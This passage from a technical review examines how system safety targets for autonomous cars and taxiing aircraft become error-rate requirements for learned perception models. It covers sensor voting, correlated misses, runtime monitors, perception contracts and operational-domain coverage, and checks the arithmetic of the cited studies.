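or 1.1 in 100,000. The last term corrects for counting triple misses three times. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, engineers would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure. The vote has apparently cut the testing to about a hundredth.

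The paper later uses the same counts for the blocked lane, where 1.1 in 100,000 is still 22 times the permitted failure probability. Three equally good sensors would meet the limit if each missed no more than 1 encounter in about 2,450. That is far easier to achieve than 1 in 2 million, but the calculation holds only if the sensors' misses are independent.

### When sensors miss together

Suppose that in 0.1% of encounters a single cause makes all three sensors fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The vote's failure probability then rises from 1.1 in 100,000 to about 101 in 100,000, roughly a 90-fold increase.

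The 1,000 encounters would not reliably reveal a common cause that makes the sensors miss together. One sensor never missed, so there were no joint misses, but the chance of seeing none would be 37% even if the true joint miss rate were 0.1%. A common cause that occurs only once in 91,000 encounters would double the predicted failure probability. Ruling that out by testing alone would take about as many encounters as testing the whole car, so most of the hundredfold reduction in testing comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently.

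Werling and colleagues call this a first analysis and give reasons to doubt the assumption. Stationary objects can be hard to distinguish from their background with both radar and lidar. A slippery road can impair both the steering and the braking meant to compensate for a steering failure. Rain both shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances.

Their main remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others, with a probability distribution for each. Where engineers can identify a common cause, they split the test data by it and estimate the miss rates separately. In an invented example, heavy spray occurs in 1% of encounters, and each of three sensors misses 10% of objects in heavy spray and 0.1% otherwise. The average miss rate is about 0.2%. If engineers treated the sensors as independent, they would predict that the vote fails in 1.2 of 100,000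 encounters. With separate miss rates, they would predict 28 in 100,000, almost 24 times as many.

The framework also estimates sensor performance separately for each scenario, because a stopped car may be hard for several sensors to detect. Engineers keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects more than one sensor. They train the channels on separate datasets. If errors remain correlated for no known reason, they can model the correlation directly.

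These methods work better for frequent, small errors than for complete misses. Reliability engineers have formulas for common-cause failures, such as the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of all failures hits every channel. Werling and colleagues point out that rare failures provide too little data to estimate that share. For complete misses with no identified common cause, the framework therefore falls back on assuming that the sensors miss independently, an assumption supported by the differences between them.

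The same problem affects parts that work one after another. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) simulates driving software that is more likely to cause an accident after a perception failure than after a correct detection. In some runs, the software's failure rate is 10⁻⁶ after a correct detection and 10⁻³ after a perception failure. An AND gate for dependent events multiplies the probability of the first event by the probability of the second given the first. An engineer who used 10⁻⁶ in both cases would therefore underestimate the probability of both parts failing by a factor of a thousand. In the study, the higher rate had only a limited effect on overall safety, because perception failures were rare.

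### What the simulation found

A fault tree treats a detection as either made or missed, but late detections also cause injuries. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop. If it starts braking 15 m from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle.

They first run track experiments to find out what affects that distance. In their example, 100 trials that change one factor at a time reveal two influences. Another 96 trials, covering every combination of four factors, also show that the angle of the stopped car matters and that its effect depends on the approach speed. The example data are synthetic, so the second result is known to be correct.

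The risk estimate then comes from a stochastic simulation, which repeats the encounter many times with random values:

1. Draw the car's speed and the position and angle of the stopped vehicle from distributions fitted to fleet data.
2. Draw a detection distance for each sensor, given those conditions.
3. Take the middle of the three distances, because the vote needs two sensors.
4. Calculate the speed of any collision and the probability of injury.

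After 100,000 repetitions, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a sampling error of about ±20%. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This scenario alone would produce more than seven times the total rate for human drivers.

Comparing this result with the vote shows how much a simple fault tree can leave out. Two or more sensors miss completely in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Even if every one of these misses led to a severe injury, they would account for at most about a fifth of the injuries. Most of the rest must come from detections that came too late.

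A sensitivity analysis, which measures how the result changes with each input, showed that the car's own speed was the main source of risk. Higher speed was associated with shorter detection distances and lengthened the braking distance. Better brake control would have helped little. The engineers could have shortened the delay by filtering the sensor signals less, but that would have caused more false stops. A lower top speed would have made the product much less useful.

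The engineers noticed that cars block the lane because the neighbouring lane is congested, so they limited how much faster the BMW may travel than the traffic beside it. They chose the limit to bring the total risk within budget, though the paper does not report the resulting risk. The example shows why the first division of a target is provisional, since the engineers reduced the risk without requiring a better detector.

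### Taking load off the model

Voting and speed limits are two ways to design a system around an imperfect model. Another is an output limit, such as a cap on steering force that applies whatever the model outputs.

Redundancy involves a trade-off between misses and false stops. If any one of the three sensors could stop the car, the predicted failure probability would fall from 1.1 in 100,000 to about 6 in a billion, but every false alarm would also stop the car. If each sensor raised a false alarm every 10 hours, the car would stop needlessly every 3.3 hours. If two sensors had to agree and each alarm lasted one second, it would stop needlessly about once every 60,000 hours. These figures also assume that the sensors' errors are independent.

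Redundancy does not make the software cheaper to develop. ISO 26262 allows less rigorous development for redundant channels only if each channel alone would meet the original requirement. Werling and colleagues conclude that imperfect sensors do not meet this condition.

A runtime monitor can catch some of the model's errors during operation. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested one on a camera-based pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Its rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the detector failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

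In a fault tree, the monitor adds an AND gate, because harm now requires both a detector failure and a missed warning. The monitor missed 2 of 31 failures, so the detector could fail about 15 times as often for the same risk. That factor is uncertain, since a monitor that misses as many as 21% of failures could plausibly produce the same result. It may also be too high, because Yang and Wang measured the detector's failures largely by the rule that the monitor checks, which makes a high catch rate likely. In one of the catches they describe, the detector's confidence dropped for three images, but it never lost the pedestrian.

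Both uncaught failures involved a pedestrian whom the detector confidently labelled as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the detector must not label a pedestrian as a statue. Engineers can check this in a simulator, but a car on the road does not have the object's true label and would need a second source of information, such as another sensor.

The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, and warn that a false alarm can cause sudden braking on a clear road. If a car passed through 20 such scenes an hour, a 3.6% rate would cause a false stop about every 80 minutes. Limiting false stops to one in 1,000 hours would require a rate of at most 1 in 20,000 scenes, and 100 runs are too few to demonstrate that.

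The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds. Yang and Wang distinguish between stopping, switching to a backup and continuing more cautiously, for instance at lower speed. A false alarm that only slows the car does less harm than one that stops it, so engineers can tolerate more of the first kind.

### Contracts between components

The limits in a fault tree hold only under certain conditions, which an assume-guarantee contract states explicitly. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines such a contract as a pair (A, G), where the guarantee G must hold whenever the assumption A does. A detector's contract might state that, in daylight without dense fog, the detector reports the distance to any pedestrian up to 40 m away with an error of at most 2 m. In dense fog, the contract places no limits on the detector's output, so another part of the system has to keep the car safe.

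Components fit together when the guarantees of one cover the assumptions of the next. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that can also derive a component requirement from a system requirement. Given a contract for the whole vehicle and one for its controller, the tool calculates what the object detector must guarantee.

A perception contract applies the idea to learned perception. It specifies, for each true state x of the world, a set M(x) of acceptable readings. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give it two conditions:

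- **Conformance.** In every environment the contract covers, the perception component's reading lies in M(x).
- **Correctness.** If the controller receives any reading in M(x), the system stays within a set of safe states.

The example car has to brake when a pedestrian is 19 m away. If its distance readings can be wrong by up to 2 m, a controller that brakes at a reading of 21 m satisfies correctness, because the reading for a person at 19 m is never above 21 m. Engineers can prove this from the controller's code and the physics of braking. Conformance is a claim about the learned model, and they can only test it on data.

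Miao and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that kept its lane and followed another vehicle. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios, but with learned perception it crashed or left its lane in 45, all in fog and rain. The researchers then used the contract in reverse to estimate which true states could have produced each reading, and the controller acted on the most dangerous of them. This made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish.

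The paper attributes the other 12 failures to broken conformance, because the true state lay outside the estimated set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The safety proof assumes 100%, and the paper acknowledges that no contract learned from data can guarantee this.

Their results also show how much the requirement on perception depends on the rest of the car, since a perception error that is safe with one steering controller can be dangerous with another. The researchers used three controllers, each in 15 of the 45 unsafe scenarios. The correction worked in all 15 scenarios with one controller but failed in 9 with another, although the perception models, weather and roads were the same.

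*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) contrasts these contracts with "weakest assumptions", the loosest conditions on perception under which the rest of the system is safe. Engineers can derive weakest assumptions without examining a particular detector, so these assumptions are a natural starting point for a component requirement. Engineers then need a perception contract to show that a real detector meets the requirement.

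Published safety proofs often leave out this connection. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of guarantees for systems that combine software and physical machinery, found that explicit assumptions about perception were less common in safety guarantees than in guarantees of feasibility or performance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that engineers who combine statistical guarantees must keep the assumptions behind each one. For example, if a 99% detection rate was measured in daylight, the calculation for the whole car must include that condition. If an updated model meets the same contract, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again.

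### Can anyone know the weights?

Engineers who have a separate error rate for each condition need to know how often each condition occurs. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, build their certification proposal on such weights. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability δ, and the developer would have to show that

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + … + ωₖPₖ ≤ δ,

where Pᵢ is the probability of failure in condition i and ωᵢ is its exposure weight, the estimated frequency of that condition in use. Their example is a camera-based emergency braking system with a δ of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a figure borrowed from aviation. They divide it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise.

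The proposal makes the regulator's value judgement public and lets developers see which condition uses up most of the budget. But the example labels the weights for glare and scratches only "high" and "low", without giving numbers. Noise gets a weight of 1 because it is always present. But if P is a failure probability per image and the camera takes 10 images a second, the weight should be 36,000 images per hour. With a weight of 1, a model could meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ and still fail 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. The sum can also miss combinations, such as glare on a scratched lens, which may be worse than either condition alone.

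Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and report no test data. Such data would be hard to obtain with their statistical method, because the inequality they use requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples to estimate a failure rate to within 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence.

Fleet data can supply weights for common conditions, as in BMW's estimate of one blocked lane every 50 hours. Weights for rare conditions are harder to estimate. If a fleet records 3 cases of severe glare in 1,000 hours, the true rate could be as high as 7.75 per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. A cautious engineer would use the higher figure, which makes the limit on the model 2.6 times stricter. Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar approach, using the upper confidence limit of one estimate to set the target for the next. The chances of error add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence support a conclusion at 95%.

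Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how uncertain performance estimates for rare conditions can be. They give a detector a separate contract for each combination of weather and time of day, and weight the results by how often each combination occurs. On a large set of street images, the detector found 65% of people overall. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22 people, and the method estimated its recall in those conditions at 25%. The weighted average was also 65%, but its uncertainty measure was about 21 times that of the simple overall estimate, because it included the limited evidence for rare conditions and the uncertainty in the weights.

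Those weights describe the image collection, but a car's route may have much more fog. The car also has to recognise the conditions correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled results from clear days as fog, the detector's estimated recall in fog rose. Even a few wrong labels visibly changed the estimate because there was so little real data.

Fleet data cannot provide a weight for a condition that nobody has thought to record, and weights change with the season, the region and the car's own behaviour. Engineers can limit exposure instead of estimating it. The traffic-jam system in BMW's example does not operate in rain, and Levy and Perl want a runtime monitor to trigger a safe manoeuvre when conditions leave the certified range. The weight for rain then depends mainly on how often the car fails to detect rain, so the rain sensor needs its own error limit.

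## How is a component's share turned into an error rate for the model?

The fault tree for the example car allows the camera component to miss 2 pedestrians in 1,000. A model developer cannot use that number directly, because the model processes images, and the camera takes many images of each pedestrian before the car has to act. If the component can raise an alarm after detecting the pedestrian in only some of those images, the model can miss the pedestrian in 1 image in 10 while the component misses far fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10. The size of this difference depends on whether the model's misses are spread across many pedestrians or concentrated on a few.

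Two 2025 studies, one on an aircraft and one on a car, calculate numbers for the model from a safety target. Each claims to be the first of its kind.

### Twelve images of a no-entry sign

Pai works with a system that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. A neural network searches the images from a forward-facing camera, and the system alerts the crew when it confirms a sign. Pilots still look out for the signs themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows up to once in 1,000 flight hours.

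The system comes from an earlier case study, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Its fault tree gives missed signs a share of 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight passes two of these signs, so the component may miss at most 2 in 10,000 signs.

The next quantity is the number of images per sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, and the detector has to work from 85 m away. The aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's reaction time of 3 seconds and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. Pai uses the earlier study's figure of twelve images, which implies about ten a second.

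The processing after the model confirms a sign if at least six of the twelve images contain a detection, in any order. The component therefore fails when the model misses the sign in seven or more images. If the model misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 7 to m = 12,

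where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of twelve. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.47 in 10,000, and the other five terms add very little. The result climbs steeply with p:

| Miss rate per image | Signs not confirmed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.124 | 2.0 (the limit) |
| 0.15 | 6.7 |
| 0.20 | 39 |

A miss rate of 0.124 just meets the target. Pai rounds this down to a maximum of 0.1, so the model requirement is a recall of at least 0.9. The difference between 0.124 and 0.1 leaves room for error when developers measure recall on a limited test set, and Pai uses half of that difference to calculate that the test needs 26,393 independent images.

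Dmitriev and colleagues set a looser requirement for the same system. According to Pai, they required only five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, which they calculated with the Poisson distribution, an approximation suited to rare events. For those values, the binomial formula above gives 4.0 unconfirmed signs in 10,000, which is twice the limit per sign but happens to equal the limit per flight. With five detections, the highest miss rate that meets the limit per sign is about 0.17.

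The requirement on the model also depends heavily on a rule outside it, which sets how many detections are needed to confirm a sign. If one detection were enough, the same target would permit a miss rate of 0.49, but false alarms would be much more common. If the detector wrongly reported a sign in 1% of images, again independently, a one-detection rule would raise a false alarm in 11% of twelve-image sequences. A six-detection rule would do so in about one in a billion. Pai leaves false positives out of the derivation and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic as a result. The derivation therefore can justify the miss rate for a six-detection rule, but not the choice of six.

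### Twelve images, one sign

The formula treats the twelve images as independent chances to see the sign, but the aircraft moves only about 1.5 m between them, and a faded sign is faded in all twelve. Pai replies that the assumption is used only to set requirements, not to verify them.

The reply is that a model with random errors falls between the best possible model, which is right about every image, and the worst, which is consistently wrong. Pai concludes from this that requirements derived from random errors are the minimum, and that any model verified to meet them will also meet the target.

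That does not follow if "meeting them" means reaching a recall of 0.9, which is neither sufficient nor necessary for the component to meet its target. A detector that misses every tenth sign completely, like the one in the stop-sign example, has a recall of exactly 0.9 but fails 500 times as often as the target allows. A detector that missed every second image of every sign would have a recall of 0.5, but the component would never fail, because it would always get six detections out of twelve.

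The first of these detectors would still fail Pai's full process, because the list of requirements also includes the original limit of 2 in 10,000 signs, and a test on real approaches would show that the component exceeds it. But the model developer would have met the model requirement, and the team would discover the failure only at the component level, after training the model. The breakdown was supposed to prevent that.

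Another requirement on Pai's list limits the share of misses in a set of twelve images to 0.187, which in practice means two images. This figure is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve. Applied to every approach, the limit could close the gap by ruling out signs that the detector always misses. But it would also reject the kind of detector that Pai assumes, because one with independent misses at a rate of 0.1 misses three or more images on 11% of approaches. Applied to the average, it adds nothing to the limit of 0.1.

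### How rare must a "never seen" sign be?

Real detectors probably fall between the two extremes, and a mixture model can describe them. Suppose a share q of sign encounters involves a sign that the detector misses in every image, while in all other encounters it misses each image independently at a rate r. If B(r) is the result of the binomial formula for r, then

P(sign not confirmed) = q + (1 − q) · B(r).

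The next table keeps the overall miss rate at 0.1 throughout, so every detector in it has a recall of exactly 0.9.

| Encounters with a never-seen sign | Miss rate in other encounters | Signs not confirmed, per 10,000 | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 6,700 | 0.100 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.099 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.091 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |

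Never-seen signs can therefore make up at most 1 in 6,700 encounters. Even if the detector never missed an image of any other sign, the limit would only rise to 1 in 5,000. At that frequency, never-seen signs change the overall miss rate by about 0.02 percentage points, which is too small to detect in any practical measurement of recall.

The share q is a share of encounters, not of signs. One faded sign beside a busy taxiway could use up the whole allowance, since every aircraft on that route would pass it. Engineers could find such a sign by driving the route, and they would learn more from that than from another thousand images taken elsewhere.

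Some objects go undetected in every frame. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) examined a benchmark for following pedestrians through video. With a permissive confidence threshold, 18% of the pedestrians' paths had no matching detection. Discarding the least confident 10% of detections raised that share to 55%. Those detectors are long out of date, and a pedestrian in a crowd is harder to detect than a sign on a pole, so the percentages do not apply to a current sign detector. The increase is still a useful warning, because many of the discarded detections, though only 10% of the total, must have been the only ones on their path.

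Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, met the same problem in an earlier safety case for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. Their detector processes lidar data ten times a second. The tracking software forgets a vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more images without braking make a crash unavoidable in the worst case. The dangerous event is therefore at least 14 misses in a stop that lasts up to 55 images, and the researchers apply the binomial formula to it. They work upwards, from a measured miss rate to an estimate of risk:

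| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The total, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is about 1 in 10,000 stops. The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they account for 89% of the total because 67 images leave a wide margin of uncertainty, which the binomial formula magnifies. More test data would reduce the estimate without any change to the detector.

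Salay and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that misses are independent for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss the car in every later image. They propose separate formulas for the two groups but do not work out the second. The mixture model gives an idea of how much the second formula would matter, since the estimated risk would double if the detector missed 1 car in 10,000 in every image.

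### Misses in bursts

A detector can also lose an object briefly and find it again. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) shows a lidar detector losing a distant car for three time steps, probably because of the distance and black surfaces that absorb the laser light. Because such causes last longer than one image, the paper describes detection as a two-state Markov chain. The object is either detectable or not, and it has a fixed probability of changing state with each new image.

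*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses the same kind of chain to insert missed detections into driving simulations. The chain's two settings are the overall share of time spent in a state and the average time before a change, which the paper varies up to ten seconds. Recall measures only the first setting.

The chain can be applied to the no-entry sign. Keep the overall miss rate at 0.1 and vary only the average length of a run of misses:

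| Average run of misses | Signs not confirmed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 images (independent misses) | 0.5 |
| 2 images | 108 |
| 3 images | 305 |

The component exceeds its limit by a factor of about 54 if the average run is only two images, or a fifth of a second, and by a factor of about 150 if it is three. With an average run of three, the model would need a recall of about 0.999 instead of 0.9 to meet the limit.

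These figures make correlation a practical problem, because it can matter even when a sign is visible for part of the approach. How long the runs of misses last for a real airport sign has to be measured. *Following the Flow* (2026) studied a different task, detecting small objects with cameras that record changes in brightness. It found that existing detectors often respond in bursts, with short stretches of hits between frequent periods of few hits, and it reports the longest gap in detection for each object alongside the usual accuracy scores. A requirement on the sign detector could also address gaps, for instance by limiting how often it misses seven of twelve images in recorded approaches.

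A requirement of this kind takes much more data to check, because a whole approach then counts as one test. Showing with 95% confidence that a component misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. A similar change of unit greatly weakened the evidence in Patel and Jung (2026), *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. They tested whether a limit on false detections of cars still holds when conditions change, for example from clear weather to rain. Counting every lidar image as independent gave a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons, but counting each continuous recording as one unit gave one in only 5. One of their datasets has 6,019 validation images, but these come from only 150 recordings.

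### A template for lane centring

The second derivation is for a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway, at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h). A model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) first look for a suitable way to write down the requirements.

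A conventional requirement might be that the detector shall report the positions of lane markings whenever they are visible, which leaves no place for an error rate. The York researchers therefore add fields for learned components to an existing template for conventional ones. The right-hand column below combines figures from the study with an invented context and confidence level.

| Field | What it specifies | Possible entry |
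|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operational design domain in which the requirement applies | Dry highway in daylight |
| Condition | When it applies | Lane markings are visible |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | Sideways error of the detected markings |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | The limit | Not more than 0.66 m |
| Input number | How many inputs the limit covers | For more than 143 consecutive images |
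| Probability of failure | How often the component may break the limit | Less than 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | How certain the claim must be | 95% |

The field for the input number is the most valuable addition. It lets engineers distinguish 143 errors scattered over an hour from 143 in a row, which recall cannot do. The confidence field is less clear. The study describes it as two different things, the share of the time for which the condition must hold and the uncertainty about the requirement, and leaves the details to later work.

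### From 1 in 100 million to three numbers

The chain of requirements has four levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The sideways error does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive images, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; the tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
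| AI component | Limits on position errors, false markings, missed markings and the number of consecutive images without a detection (fewer than 94) |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 and a mean squared position error below "0.66 m" |

The upper levels are easy to follow. Perception receives 47% of the permitted failure probability, a share based on published failure rates for the components of automated cars. A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.7 m lane has 0.95 m of space on each side, so an error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m. The tracker's 0.94 seconds correspond to 94 images, which implies 100 images a second. At that rate, the 143 images last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 m.

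The model's numbers are harder to justify. For accuracy, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors persist because successive images resemble each other. They start with a failure probability for one image, multiply it by 1.05 for each successive image, and require the cumulative probability over 143 images to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They report that the starting value must be below 0.027, so accuracy must be at least 0.973.

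The study does not print the equation, and the result is difficult to reproduce. A probability that starts at 0.027 and grows cannot end up below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. On the plainest reading, the probability grows by a factor of 1.05 per image, or about 1,070 over 143 images, so the starting value would have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹³. It is also unclear what period the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ covers. If it applies to each stretch of 143 images, an hour contains about 2,500 such stretches, and the failure probability per hour is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, over 300 times the share given to perception.

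The paper sets the requirement at 0.889, lower than the calculated 0.973, after balancing the calculated value against safeguards elsewhere in the design and the results of offline validation. Either could be a good reason to require less of the model, but the paper does not give the size of either effect. Readers therefore cannot check whether the two together justify allowing four times as many errors (11.1% instead of 2.7%).

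Recall and precision come from two further limits. The model may report no marking for at most 0.798 of inputs, and its misses and false reports together may not exceed 0.027. The first limit appears to come from the rule about 94 images, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation treats the images as independent, although the earlier accuracy calculation assumes they are not.

The second limit contradicts the accuracy requirement. The study defines the failure probability per image as one minus accuracy, so a limit of 0.027 on all errors requires an accuracy of at least 0.973, and a model with an accuracy of 0.889 exceeds the limit. The recall and precision values are also incompatible with the limit, at least on a normal highway. If every image contains a marking, a model with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 is wrong in 9.4% of cases. It would stay within 2.7% only if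 markings were present in at most 29% of cases.

The accuracy requirement of 0.889 also has no effect, because any model that meets the recall and precision requirements has an accuracy of at least 0.906, whatever the mix of images.

For position, the limit on the mean squared error is given as 0.66 m, but a squared error in metres has the unit m². If the intended limit is 0.66 m², the typical error could be 0.81 m, more than the 0.66 m that perception allows. If the intended limit is a typical error of 0.66 m, the limit on the mean squared error should be 0.44 m². Neither limit prevents a long run of errors. A model whose markings were 1.5 m off in 150 consecutive images out of 1,000, and exact in all others, would have a mean squared error of 0.34 m². It would meet both limits but violate the requirement on perception.

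The same thing happens to accuracy. In a test with 10,000 images, an accuracy of 0.889 allows 1,110 errors. If they all occurred on one stretch of road, the car would drive for 11 seconds, or about 340 m, with wrong lane markings. The window of 143 images used at the perception level is lost at the model level, where every requirement is an average. A better translation would keep the window by having the model developer show how often the model is wrong for 143 images in a row, and the template already has a field for this.

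A precision of 0.995 also counts all false markings equally. The researchers consider false markings closer to the car than the real one more dangerous than those further away, because they are more likely to pull the car off course. They want this difference to guide the thresholds, but the model requirements do not yet reflect it.

Shahbeigi and colleagues are stricter than Pai about errors that repeat. They argue that probabilities cannot deal with systematic failures, which a particular input or a gap in the training data triggers every time, and that developers must remove them. If validation reveals any reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the team has to repeat the safety process. Under this rule, the aircraft project would stop if the model missed a single sign in all twelve images, and it could not resume until someone had explained the failure, whatever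 the recall. The rule would be demanding in practice because a deterministic model repeats every error when given the same images. The team would need to separate systematic failures from the occasional misses that an accuracy of 0.889 permits, and the study does not provide a way to do so.

The full chain applies to one set of driving conditions, and the researchers plan to cover the rest of the operational design domain by repeating the requirements for other sets. They call their guidance preliminary and defer the full technical derivations to a follow-up paper, which may include the missing equations. For now, another team could adopt the template and the practice of recording a reason for each link, but it would have to calculate its own thresholds.

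## Which operating conditions and which data must be specified?

The lane-centring requirements cover one set of driving conditions. To extend them to the whole operational design domain, engineers first need to list every condition that can change the camera image and how far each may vary. The requirements on training and test data follow from that list.

### Scene and signal

An operational design domain does not fully specify a model's input, because the model receives only an array of numbers. In Hawkins's terms, the semantic part of the input space describes the scene, and the syntactic part describes the format of the signal. The semantic part follows ISO 34503, a standard for writing down operational design domains.

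An input can satisfy one part and violate the other. A picture of a stop sign in light rain may be within the domain but have half the expected resolution because a garage fitted a different camera. A sharp picture of the right size may show a snowstorm that the domain excludes. Software can easily check the format of every image. In the stop-sign example, preprocessing may reject images that are too dark or noisy and trigger a safe state, so the model developer can assume that the model never receives them. Checking the scene is harder because recognising snow is itself a perception task.

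Many attributes of the domain make no difference to the model. In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues tag each attribute as relevant or irrelevant and keep the irrelevant ones on record, so that a reviewer can see they were considered. Their examples are road surface quality, which affects lane detection, and ambient temperature, which "may not". Tagging temperature as irrelevant would need evidence, because *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade a camera's image.

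### Robustness over a table of conditions

The stop-sign detector has to reach its required score of 0.90 over these conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

The wording does not specify whether the detector must reach 0.90 in every combination or only on average. If an average is enough, a detector could pass by scoring 0.95 in most combinations while detecting nothing in about one in twenty. Only the stricter reading describes robustness.

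"Medium fog" also needs a definition, such as a range of visibility in metres, so that two teams can agree on which images show it. The table, which Hawkins calls a simplified list, leaves out distance, even though the component requirement applies up to 80 m. A sign at that distance is only an eighth as wide in the image as one at 10 m.

Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the domain into partial operational domains and attach performance requirements to each, rather than setting one threshold for the whole table. They begin with one partial domain, such as a highway in sunshine, and create the next by changing an attribute that affects the model, such as sun to rain. They stop when the partial domains together cover every relevant attribute. Requirements can then be stricter where needed. For instance, a car takes longer to stop in rain, so its detector may have to detect objects from further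 away.

The study represents each partial domain as a tree of attributes and merges the trees to check coverage. This check could overstate coverage. For example, if one partial domain is a sunny city and another is a rainy highway, the merged tree contains sun, rain, city and highway, so it appears to cover rain in the city, which nobody has examined. Engineers can avoid this by changing one attribute at a time and keeping a list of the combinations.

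### Scratches, dirt and ageing

A camera also changes with age and use. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues start from an earlier list of thirty "noise factors" that affect car cameras. Their own table has 22 factors in five groups, and each factor has two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, is insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. They then apply situation coverage, which means listing the possible combinations of conditions in a grid and checking that each has been considered. Each row of a grid becomes the condition in one robustness requirement. For example, one requirement is that the component shall identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 m away when the lens is scratched and partly blocked.

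The five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. Combining all five would give about 80 million rows. The method avoids this by never combining factors from different groups, so no row pairs a scratched lens with a sensor dazzled by bright light.

Removing impossible combinations shortens only one of the paper's grids, from 144 rows to 108, although the paper says this step keeps the grids small. Two of the four rows it prints from that grid also appear to break its own rules. One of these rows has a scratched lens without an obstruction, but the paper lists the two as occurring together.

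The method leaves out factors that only slow the camera or make it drop images, because they do not alter the images that arrive. These factors still affect the component, so they need a separate component requirement. For example, if a camera delivers only six of the twelve images of an airport sign, a rule that requires six detections fails after a single miss.

This is a position paper that assumes expert input and reports no experiments. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) had already noted that hardly anyone had measured how well situation coverage finds faults.

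### If a person can still see it

Someone also has to decide how much frost or fog the model must tolerate. Hawkins wants the stop-sign detector to be no worse in fog than a competent driver, but the evidence in the BSI example comes from a test that uses artificial haze and includes no drivers.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured people. About 2,000 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. The researchers had altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise. Because the same added brightness can improve a dark picture and ruin a bright one, they measured the visible change in the picture instead of the setting that produced it:

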